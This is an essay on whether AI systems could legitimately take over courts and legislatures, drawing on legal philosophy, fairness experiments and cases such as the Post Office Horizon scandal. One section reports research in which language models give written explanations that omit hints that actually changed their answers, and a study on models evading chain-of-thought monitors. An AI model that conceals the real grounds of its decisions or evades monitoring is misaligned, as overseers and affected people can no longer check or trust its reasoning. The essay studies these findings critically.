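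The condition might also apply to a whole people. A country could have reason to write its own constitution even if a machine would write a better one. But Raz had individuals in mind, and no single citizen decides what a constitution says, so extending the condition to a people requires a separate argument.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority passes his test. Otherwise they would obey the right authority only by luck. An AI court could probably meet this condition only while people could still check its work.

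Raz also held that a directive can have authority only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how people should behave. The New Digest's *Congress.AI* asks whether a law can be a law if no human wrote it. The water meter bill in Porto Alegre passes Raz's test because the councillors made it their view by voting for it, regardless of who wrote it. The AI legislature's table of repair periods passes only if an AI system can have a view. A system that weighs landlords' costs against tenants' comfort and defends the result seems to have something close to a view, though anyone who accepts Davis's argument about the first person will disagree.

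### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that the service conception explains why obeying can be sensible, but not why anyone owes obedience. A woman may retire richer if she follows a financial adviser's instructions exactly. If she buys a boat instead, she may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged the adviser.

David Estlund makes a similar point about politics in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but argues that this knowledge doesn't entitle them to rule. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

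Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Rule by experts fails this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Even a group that looks wise, such as university graduates, may share biases that nobody has noticed. The same suspicion applies to AI. A tenant who thinks secure homes matter more than property rights could reasonably reject a Hercules that favours owners, however many precedents it has processed.

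This objection remains even if AI decides well, because a system can be good without that being clear to every reasonable person. But an AI system could in principle pass Estlund's test. If the evidence for its judgement became as hard to dispute as the evidence that aeroplanes fly, a reasonable person might have no grounds for rejecting its authority. Such evidence is easier to imagine for deciding when the heating failed than for deciding how to weigh homes against property.

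Estlund also thinks results matter. If treating everyone equally were all that mattered, a society could choose its laws by tossing a coin. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to choose better laws than a coin toss would.

Other democratic theorists put more weight on equality. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests, so giving them an equal say lets everyone see that they are being treated as equals. If only landlords could make housing law, tenants would have a complaint even if the law happened to be fair.

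Full delegation is an odd case for this argument because it takes the vote away from everybody. Neither the tenant nor her landlord has a say, and a machine that isn't a person may not be the tenant's social superior. An egalitarian could reply that whoever chooses the system's aims is her superior. If nobody chooses them, the democrat needs a different claim, that citizens should make their own law. Bentham's Bulldog, who finds it plausible that participation matters only for its results, would reject that claim.

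The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that legal norms are valid only if everyone they affect could agree to them in rational discussion. An AI legislature might skip the discussion and try to calculate what people would agree to. But people often find out what they want by arguing about it. A landlord and a tenant, for example, might each give up a demand after hearing the other out. If so, there may be no agreement to predict until the discussion has taken place.

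### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument for role-reversible judgement is also about equality, but it doesn't depend on who controls the machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they set accuracy aside because they expect better technology to weaken the claim that humans catch machines' errors. They care that the person who judges could change places with the person she judges.

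Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day face a jury under the same law, so her verdict is a form of self-government. An AI juror cannot be tried under the law it applies. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

Other courts fit the argument less well. An American immigration judge has to be a US citizen, so she will never need to seek asylum in her own court. An adult who sits in a youth court can't become a young defendant. Either these courts lack legitimacy or, as seems more likely, role reversal is only one of several things that support a court's legitimacy.

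It is also unclear what would count as a robot defendant. The AI agents Kolt describes can already break the law, and a court could one day order a company to switch one off for fraud. But the agent would be in the tenant's position only if it had something to lose.

### The threat of algocracy

Danaher applied Estlund's problem to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm. He thinks a legitimate way of making public decisions should produce good outcomes and also let people understand the decisions and take part in them. As algorithms improve, these aims come into conflict, because the best way to get good outcomes may be a process no human can follow.

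Danaher considers whether people should resist such systems or accommodate them, and doubts that either will work. Resistance could mean giving up better outcomes. Accommodation might mean human review, or personal AI tools that help people keep up. But a reviewer who can't follow the system's reasoning adds little.

An AI court that honestly explained its decisions would reduce Danaher's worry about understanding but would do less for participation. The tenant could argue with the court, but she could never help replace it or change the law it applied.

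In *Artificially Intelligent Law*, Solum (2019) imagines a legal system that can generate legal norms, apply them, and use deep learning to modify them, much as the AI legislature turned "a reasonable time" into a table of repair periods. He would judge whether such a system is just and legitimate by looking at what it can do and comparing it with similar human systems, such as regulatory agencies, which makes the problem look smaller.

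This comparison is fair, and it doesn't always favor agencies. If officials at a housing agency had written the table, the tenant would not have elected them and might never have heard about their consultation. But an agency gets its power from an elected legislature, which can rewrite the agency's mandate or abolish the agency. An AI system that replaced the agency could depend on the legislature in the same way. Under full delegation, the legislature is an AI system too, so Solum's comparison supports replacing an agency more than it supports replacing the whole legal order.

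### A vote for full delegation

Suppose a country tries to supply the missing democratic backing by holding a referendum. After a fair campaign, 70% of voters choose to hand every legal decision to AI.

A referendum to hand legal decisions to AI would surely give the system some legitimacy. Elected legislatures let central banks set interest rates, and few people think this makes every rate rise illegitimate. On Raz's theory, though, the vote matters less, because authority depends on how well a system serves people. A system that served them well enough could have authority without a referendum, and winning one would not give authority to a system that served them badly.

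For democrats, the first problem is the 30% who lost the vote. Losing voters normally have reason to accept a result because they had an equal say and can try to reverse it later. This referendum takes away that chance, because the majority has given away the minority's share in lawmaking along with its own.

Even a unanimous people may not be able to hand all legal decisions to AI. John Locke argued that a legislature can't transfer lawmaking to anyone else, because it holds that power on the people's behalf. His argument rules out full delegation by ordinary statute, but perhaps not by referendum. Jean-Jacques Rousseau went further and held that a people dissolves itself if it simply promises to obey.

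In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made a related argument about individuals. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his freedom, so respect for freedom can't require anyone to enforce the sale. Mill objected to the loss of all future choices, which good treatment does not restore. The comparison is therefore relevant, though harsh, since the AI systems are supposed to serve the voters, while a slave owner exploits the slave.

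Voters might also have few alternatives. In *'Therefore the law is slacked, and judgment doth never go forth'*, Floudas expects the flood of litigation from cheap legal apps to make societies either ban the apps or appoint AI judges. He remarks that the public is not demanding robot judges. If the backlog of cases had reached several decades, even a referendum free of fraud and threats could offer voters only a choice between AI courts and no working courts.

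It is harder to justify binding a child born the year after the referendum, who had no vote in it. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Most constitutions do not expire and routinely bind people who never voted on them, but this is easier to accept because later generations can amend them.

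A child born after a society votes to hand all legal decisions to AI has no say in that vote. If she can grow up and vote to end the delegation, her generation can give or refuse its own consent, but a delegation that voters can revoke is not quite full. If she can't end it, its only justification apart from its results is a vote by people who may be dead.

A new referendum every 20 years would meet Jefferson's objection. But voters who had never seen a human court might find it hard to judge what they were renewing, or to carry out a vote to stop. A free vote can probably legitimise delegation only while people remain able to end it.

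### Avery's hard problem

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether AI systems would be making law at all. He borrows his terms from the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguished the "easy" problems of how the mind functions from the "hard" problem of why conscious experience exists. Avery calls accuracy, bias and transparency easy problems because people can at least imagine what would solve them. His hard problem is whether law that AI writes or substantially shapes can have the legitimacy of human law, even if the words are identical. He leaves the question open but gives three kinds of support for taking it seriously.

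Deliberation may be part of what law is, as well as a way of producing it. Avery describes a woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court. A machine could apply the rules to her statement perfectly, but a hearing is also supposed to give her someone who listens, responds to her arguments and takes responsibility for the decision. He draws on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, for whom due process involves one person hearing another.

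This is a good account of what people want from a hearing, but plenty of law works without one. Germany's automated payment orders, for example, bind debtors who don't object, even though nobody has heard their side. Human deliberation therefore can't be necessary for every legal act, though a legal system with no human deliberation anywhere would still be new.

Avery also relies on Davis's argument that moral judgement requires a first-person standpoint. He considers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that human consciousness may itself be an illusion, and answers that people at least live inside it, because they treat reasons as their own and accept blame. But he acknowledges that AI might be conscious without anyone realising it, so this support is as uncertain as Davis's premise about machines.

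Avery's remaining support comes from how people respond to law. The legal scholar Donald Regan described law as having a "halo", meaning that people feel it deserves moral respect. To show why losing this halo might matter, Avery imagines two identical apples. When you pick up the second, you have no sense that it is food or worth keeping. He thinks a reasonable observer might conclude that it isn't an apple.

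This seems wrong about apples, because the second apple would still feed anyone who ate it. It is closer to the truth about banknotes, which stop being money if nobody accepts them. Law resembles money, since a code that no official or citizen treats as binding is just a text. But if acceptance is what AI law lacks, the hard problem could disappear once people got used to AI law, so their reactions today can't show that AI and law are permanently incompatible.

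### What people think of AI judges

*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) used a survey and two experiments to measure law's moral authority. In one experiment, participants all read the same ruling about the use of a public park, but were told either that the court had worked without AI, that it had used AI for research, or that AI had both researched and drafted the ruling. Participants gave the fully human ruling the most moral authority and the AI-drafted ruling the least. Even using AI only for research reduced the ruling's authority somewhat. The other experiment, on statutes, produced the same order. Avery acknowledges that studies of this kind are few, rely mainly on surveys and have modest samples.

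Larger experiments have tested whether people think AI judges are fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had Americans read about a man who is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum 15-year sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decided the case, and both were described as highly competent. The stories also varied in whether the man got a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy or hard to understand. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment used only the bail case.

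| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, first experiment (1,710 people) | Effect on rating, second experiment (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to understand | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised scores about as much as using an algorithm lowered them. An algorithm with both therefore scored about as well as a human judge with neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". This comparison favors the algorithm, because hearings and clear reasoning helped human judges about as much, so a human judge with both would again score higher.

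The type of case affected ratings more than the type of judge. In the first experiment, the human arbitrator who refused the camera refund scored about 3.6 on average, while the algorithm that sent John to prison for 15 years scored about 4.4. Participants may have rated the arbitrator lower because they believed John about the camera or disliked the retailer's requirement that he go to arbitration.

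Chen and colleagues also estimated why people in the bail experiment thought the algorithm was less fair. They attributed about 29% of the gap in perceived fairness to beliefs about accuracy, 27% to beliefs about thoroughness, 12% to beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective, and only 2% to beliefs about whether John had a chance to voice his arguments. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that can't be verified from the data. If they are roughly right, much of the gap could close in a legal paradise, where people would have good reason to think the AI was accurate and thorough.

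Explaining a decision to the person it affects can also narrow the gap. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on a university application, a child's daycare place and a refugee's request to move to another city. Participants thought decisions were fairer when the reasons applied the criteria to the individual's case than when they only stated the criteria. Applying the criteria to the case made automated decisions seem fairer by a larger margin than human ones, and largely closed the gap.

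People may see an algorithm's legal decision as just as fair as a human's if a human signs off on it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 7,651 participants, on a procedure in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. Overall, this procedure eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

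That result seems to conflict with Avery's finding that using AI even for research reduces a ruling's moral authority, but the experiments measured different things. A tenant might think a judge who used AI had followed a fair procedure, yet feel less moral pressure to obey the judgment than if the judge had worked without AI.

### Public opinion and the right to rule

Human-washing illustrates why people's attitudes can't prove that an authority is legitimate. A judge who glances at the AI's recommendation and signs it may make the eviction seem fairer, but she gives the tenant almost nothing that a fully automated court would not. AI could also help courts win trust they don't deserve. *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* predicts that judges will use AI-enhanced rhetoric to promote their own legitimacy and that the public will become more cynical in response. It suggests that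 some courts may ban AI writing tools to keep the authority that comes from authorship.

Unfavourable attitudes can't prove that a law is illegitimate either. When the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, most Americans disapproved of such marriages, but the ruling still bound the states. Avery himself cites the case as an example of law helping to change public attitudes.

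The participants in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* gave their ratings in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people who had lived with a reliable AI court for years might answer very differently. Even if they trusted it more, that would not answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose objection does not depend on the machine making mistakes. It would not fully answer Estlund either, because he asks what every reasonable person could accept, and even a large majority in a survey can leave some reasonable people out.

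Avery sometimes blurs this distinction. He defines legitimacy in terms of whether people see the law as fair and therefore trust and obey it, but his hard problem is about "normative legitimacy", which sounds like the right to bind people. When a positivist objects that text becomes law if it is adopted through the proper procedure, he replies that this settles only whether the law is valid, not how it secures legitimacy "in the eyes of those it governs". He is right that valid law can lack legitimacy, as many statutes passed under dictatorships have, but his reply addresses only perceived legitimacy.

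Public attitudes matter indirectly. People obey the law partly because they think it is fair, and Raz thought many of the benefits of authority, such as getting everyone to follow the same rule, depend on most people obeying. If landlords and tenants widely ignored an AI court, it could no longer settle their disputes. On Raz's theory, it would then lose much of its claim to obedience, however good its rulings were.

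## Accountability: who answers when a decision is wrong

Even an AI court with an undisputed right to decide would sometimes get a case wrong. Suppose the maintenance log in the eviction case records two visits by a plumber. He ordered a part six days after the boiler broke and fitted it in the seventh week. The court mistakes the first visit for the repair, finds that six days was quick enough, and evicts the tenant. By the time anyone notices, she and her daughter are sleeping on her sister's floor.

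A human judge with four minutes to read the file could easily make the same mistake. In either case, accountability means that someone should give the tenant reasons, hear her challenge, correct the error, compensate her, and take the blame.

| Part | With a human judge | Under full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A few sentences, which may not mention the plumber's first visit | As much detail as she wants, in plain language, with the log entry attached |
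| Challenge | An appeal to a higher court, with a deadline, fees and probably a need for a lawyer | A new hearing by a different AI system, perhaps within the hour |
| Correction | The higher court cancels the order months later, when another family may be living in the flat | The second system cancels the order that day and searches for other cases with the same misreading |
| Compensation | Nothing from the judge, and usually nothing from the state | A payment from a public fund, if the AI legislature has set one up |
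| Blame | Perhaps a sharp sentence in the appeal ruling | No human decided the case, so no human bears it |

No court offers the AI version today, but human courts are weaker on several of these parts than people might expect. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues note in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that appeal courts typically reconsider only the legal arguments and assume that the trial court got the facts right. Such an appeal could easily miss a misread log.

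Judges are also immune from lawsuits over their rulings. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to speak for the girl, who thought doctors were removing her appendix. She learned the truth only after she married. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that she could not sue him. The usual defence of immunity is that a judge who feared lawsuits might favour whichever party was more likely to sue.

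Judges rarely lose their jobs either. By 2025 the US Senate had removed only eight federal judges, mostly for misconduct such as bribery or tax evasion. Judge Henry Wingate himself replaced the Mississippi order that cited people who did not exist, and he later granted an injunction in the same case before an appeals court reassigned the case to another judge.

An AI court could therefore match or beat a human one on everything except blame, provided that someone pays for its mistakes. The AI can't pay for them itself. *Agents Aren't Agents* makes this point about private law, where an AI agent has no assets or freedom that a court could take away. If the tenant's own agent had failed to send the court the second log entry, she would have to claim against the company that provided the agent. That company may have built its product on another firm's model, and its terms of service may cap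 its liability or force her into arbitration. A legislature could ban such terms, so this problem comes from current contracts and need not be permanent.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Ten pages of reasons help the tenant find the mistake only if they describe what actually produced the decision. Researchers call such an explanation "faithful" and have often found language models' explanations unfaithful.

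Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two language models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The explanations they produced justified the chosen answer on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern.

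Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

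Part of the cause may be that models learn to explain themselves from human texts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. A model trained on judicial opinions might likewise describe its decisions as judges describe theirs, regardless of how it reached them.

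These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their scores are a poor guide to the newest systems. More encouragingly, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. Working through a long maintenance log may be that hard, but a model may not need written steps to decide at the end whether seven weeks was "reasonable".

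Human judges' stated reasons don't always reflect what influenced their decisions either. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, cites a study which found that judges gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost, though presumably none of them gave the loss as a reason. He also cites a finding that parole judges are more generous after lunch, but this is less reliable because prisoners without lawyers tended to have their cases heard last before each break.

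When the rule is firm, it is reasonable to say that a hidden influence on the court doesn't matter if the statute and the evidence justify the order. If the law allows ten days for a repair and it took seven weeks, the landlord loses regardless of what else influenced the court. But under a standard like "a reasonable time", there are respectable arguments on both sides, so an influence that nobody mentions can decide who wins.

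Suppose the tenant's postcode tipped the AI judge's decision against her, but its judgment discussed only the shortage of spare parts. An appeal system would find nothing wrong by reading the judgment, but it could rerun the case with a different postcode to see whether the result changed, then do the same for ten thousand other tenants. Nobody can do this with a human judge, who would remember the case.

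Appeals against AI decisions should therefore include a fresh hearing and experiments of this kind, and give much less weight to the first system's written reasons. But the experiments reveal only the influences that someone thinks to test, and the tenant's agent can't run them without access to the system. An appeal system built on the same model might also share its bias against her postcode.

### The Post Office's false shortfalls

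The British Post Office scandal shows how long correction can take when people trust a computer's records. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. Bugs in Horizon made it show shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the money anyway and prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself.

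About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted in the Post Office Horizon scandal, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that more than 10,000 people were seeking redress and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

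Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. Human prosecutors brought the charges, and human judges and juries convicted people on its figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the sub-postmasters had no way to get that evidence. Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted handing it over when sub-postmasters sued. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the inquiry, found that senior staff knew the system had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025).

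A supporter of full delegation could fairly use this as evidence against human courts. An AI court that heard every case might have noticed that hundreds of previously honest shopkeepers had apparently started stealing soon after the same software arrived, and it could have ordered disclosure of the error log in the first case. This is plausible, but it assumes the court would have questioned computer evidence. If it had treated Horizon's data as reliable, all its appeals would probably have rested on the same assumption, and it would have convicted people faster.

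The scandal also shows that a log is useful only if someone outside the organisation can force its release. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The government set up an inquiry the next year, but it could not compel witnesses or documents until it became statutory in June 2021 (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Parliament cancelled hundreds of convictions in 2024, some more than twenty years old.

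Compensation was also slow. The inquiry criticised the Post Office and its lawyers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" in many claims. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes a passage saying that a significant percentage of the postmasters who died during the inquiry had not received the full redress they were owed. STV News' *At least 13 postmasters may have taken their own lives* reports that Williams recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by public bodies. Such a body would not need a human to assess each claim, and an automated scheme with generous rules might have paid many of those postmasters before they died.

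### Software that officials could not explain

American agencies have made similar mistakes with software that did take decisions. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how, in 2016, Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess disabled people at home and let an algorithm set their hours of care. The algorithm cut an amputee's hours because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, and its designers and vendors could not or would not explain it.

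In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud, and the state took money from their wages, tax refunds and bank accounts without first letting them contest the accusation. Some people went bankrupt or lost their homes. The state later reviewed the fraud cases, reversed 64% of them and promised $21 million in refunds.

Most critics of such systems want to restore the rights that people had before, such as notice and a fair hearing. Calo and Citron think automation also undermines the justification for giving agencies power. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and the usual justification for letting agencies make binding rules and decisions is that they have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. An agency that hands its work to software it doesn't understand gives up both its expertise and its flexibility. Calo and Citron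 argue that Congress could then buy the software itself and would not need the agency.

This is a strong argument against the Arkansas system, but it could also support full delegation. If agencies should have power because of their expertise and flexibility, a system with more of both than any official would have a better claim to it. Calo and Citron's case depends on the software being crude and rigid. They want agencies to choose technology that adds to their expertise, not to avoid it altogether.

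Their evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, so they acknowledge that it may show either the worst cases or a small part of a larger problem. Some of it concerns human error rather than failures of automation. For example, the US government wrongly put Rahinah Ibrahim, an academic, on its No-Fly List in 2004. Evidence at her trial showed that an FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly. A court cleared her only ten years later, and government secrecy did much to prolong the error.

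Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects algorithms to make government more accurate and thinks they might follow democratic institutions' instructions more faithfully than officials do. He worries most that an automated state would show people less empathy, though he warns against overstating how much empathy officials show now.

### The responsibility gap

It was not hard to find people who had behaved badly in any of these cases. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines would create cases where nobody had behaved badly. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who uses a machine as the manual instructs is responsible for the results, unless the machine is defective, in which case the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits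 neither case.

Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The building's owner did nothing wrong. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The delay wasn't a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

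Unlike this lift, an AI judge need not keep learning while in use. Developers usually finish training a language model before they release it, and a court could use the same version for years. But the developers still couldn't predict every decision, so keeping the model fixed would only narrow the responsibility gap.

The bigger weakness in Matthias's argument is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular accident. A council that removes the barriers from a level crossing doesn't know which driver will die there, but can foresee that someone may. Whoever installs a court that misreads one log in ten thousand has chosen that error rate. Matthias mentions that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a warning but treats this as a separate question, though it is probably the main one for a court that decides millions of cases.

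Several parties could fill the gap. The developers know most about the system, and a law could make them pay for every wrongful eviction, whether or not they were careless. The operator, such as a courts ministry, chose the system and can switch it off. The state can compensate the tenant from taxes, as Matthias says societies already do for some accidents that are nobody's fault. With so many candidates, each may blame the others, as the agency and its suppliers did in Arkansas. A statute could prevent this by naming the responsible party in advance.

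But full delegation leaves no human in the ministry, and AI systems might also design the next version of the court. The state could still pay, because payments can be made without a human, though no official would have made the choice.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps that people tend to group together as "responsibility". They concern who is culpable, whether people can explain what they and their machines did, whether officials answer to the public, and whether anyone feels obliged to prevent the next mistake. Better logs and explanations would help with the second gap, but an insurance fund would not help with any of the four.

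### Wanting someone to blame

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks compensating victims is the easier problem. Insurance can do it, and so can strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. He is more interested in what he calls the retribution gap, which opens when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment.

His argument begins with evidence that people instinctively look for a culprit and want the punishment to fit the wrong. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. Robots probably lack the mental capacities that make punishment appropriate, and their makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it. Large teams also build these systems, so each person bears very little of whatever blame remains. Punishing a company instead doesn't seem to satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual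 bankers to suffer, not just their banks.

Danaher considers borrowing the military doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders answer for crimes their troops commit. Senior managers would agree in advance to answer for their machines. This might make them more careful, but it can also be unjust. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although he had lost contact with many of them and said he hadn't known about the atrocities.

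If nobody deserves punishment for a wrong decision, it isn't obvious that punishing nobody is a problem. Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist, who wants only the guilty to suffer, has no grounds for complaint. He worries instead that people will pick scapegoats or lose respect for the law. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and questions the retributive intuitions themselves with a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it comes from.

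The retribution gap is also smaller in courts than on roads or in factories. A human judge would not go to prison for misreading a maintenance log, so an AI judge doesn't deprive the tenant of someone to punish. The gap matters more where a human decision-maker would have been guilty of wrongdoing, such as taking a bribe from the landlord or hiding known bugs. If an AI court had concealed its errors for ten years, people would want someone to blame and might choose the nearest human, such as the plumber who wrote the ambiguous log entry in the eviction case.

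### What a responsible person adds

Pasquale wants a human for a different reason. He argues that legal reasons must come, in ordinary language, from a person who is responsible for them. His example of law without such a person is a traffic camera that issues a fine, allows no appeal, and takes the money from the driver's bank account. No official's prejudice affects the fine, but Pasquale thinks automation has only moved responsibility from officials to programmers. He wants the law to attribute each automated judgment to particular people and make them explain it.

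Pasquale accepts automation for simple matters such as fishing licences, and recommends software that helps lawyers instead of replacing them. In 2019 he wrote that even the keenest supporters of legal automation didn't want robot judges to hand down prison sentences. Kieffaber's Judge.AI, which applies every criminal statute, shows how much the debate has changed since then. Pasquale also says that humans will always be responsible for legal decisions until some algorithm can write its own successors. Full delegation would probably include such algorithms, leaving no programmer for the law to hold responsible.

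Even after the tenant has her flat back, fair compensation and a true account of the mistake, the person responsible could still offer her an apology, which is more than a courtesy. The Horizon inquiry told the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu to publish a plan for restorative justice, in which those responsible for harm meet the people they hurt and try to repair it. Michigan apologised for its false accusations. An AI court could write a better apology than most officials, but it would feel no shame and lose nothing by admitting fault. Some tenants would mind this very much, while others would not care once they had the money.

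An apology seems too small a reason to keep human judges if they would wrongly evict more people than AI would. So the accountability objection is weak for individual mistakes once the remedies work.

The accountability argument is much stronger when it concerns responsibility for the whole system. A minister who would lose her job if the AI court wrongly evicted one tenant in fifty has a reason to look for errors the court hasn't found. Full delegation would remove her role. AI auditors might do the work better than her staff, but no person would be responsible for noticing what they missed.

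Keeping the minister would not guarantee that she took responsibility. Valvoda and colleagues warn that automating judges could weaken policymakers' accountability even if the technical problems were solved, and a minister could always blame the software. A statute could rule out that excuse in advance, much as command responsibility does. The statute would be fairer to her than the tribunal was to Yamashita, because she would know the terms before she took the job and could switch the court off.

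## Legal agency: what people lose if they no longer act legally

Suppose all the remedies work. The AI court corrects its mistake about the plumber's visits the same day, compensates the tenant for the nights on her sister's floor and gives her a truthful explanation of what went wrong. Her only part in the case has been to read messages on her phone. If she has still lost something through full delegation, it is her legal agency, the capacity to take part in law.

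Legal agency has five parts. The table separates what each part achieves for the tenant from what she might gain by doing it herself.

| Part of legal agency | What the tenant does | Value of the result | Possible value of doing it herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the law | Learns that she may withhold rent if repairs take too long | Nobody cheats her | She understands the terms on which she lives with her landlord |
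| Guiding herself by it | Decides that five weeks is too long and withholds some rent | Her conduct is lawful | She made the judgement and can defend it |
| Using legal powers | Signs a lease, makes a will, agrees a settlement | She gets suitable terms | The commitments are her own |
| Contesting | Files a defence, questions the landlord, appeals | Errors come to light | She answers her accuser in person |
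| Taking part in change | Votes, joins a tenants' union, brings a test case | The law improves | She helps make the rules she lives under |

Anyone who accepts the results premise would delete the last column. That is probably close to right for knowledge of the law, since few people want to know the rules on boiler repairs for their own sake. For legal powers and contesting, whether it is right depends on the act. Most people would happily let a machine renew their car insurance, but few would let it plead guilty for them.

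American courts protect a defendant's control over his own case even when it may hurt him. At a Louisiana murder trial in 2011, Robert McCoy insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and, hoping to save him from a death sentence, told the jury that McCoy had killed the three victims. The jury sentenced him to death anyway. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ordered a new trial, without asking whether the lawyer's strategy had changed the outcome, because the choice to admit guilt belonged to McCoy.

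A man who says he is innocent seems to have an interest in nobody else confessing for him, whatever the jury decides, even if a supporter of full delegation could call that ruling a mistake. The tenant has a weaker interest of this kind because her case is mostly about money and dates, though it would feel different if the landlord accused her of inventing the cold weeks.

### Hart's private legislator

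Hart thought that earlier philosophers had misunderstood legal powers because they saw all law as orders backed by threats. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he objects that the rules for making wills, contracts and marriages don't order anyone to do anything. If a woman's will lacks a second witness, it has no effect, but she has broken no law and faces no punishment. In another chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he puts these private powers in the same class as public ones, such as a legislature's, because people use both to create, change and end duties. He called the citizen who holds private powers a "private legislator", who would be a "mere duty-bearer" without them.

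If the tenant delegated all her legal decisions to AI, she would go back to only bearing duties. New duties would still arise in her name, and they might suit her better than any she would have chosen, but she would no longer create them. Hart's analysis describes this loss precisely but does not show that it is bad.

Hart came closer to an objection when he described what a legal system needs in order to exist. People must generally obey its rules, and officials must accept the standards that identify which rules are valid. In a healthy society, ordinary people also accept the law as a standard for their own and each other's behaviour, but in an extreme case only officials would. Hart wrote that such a society "might be deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but he saw no reason to deny that it had law.

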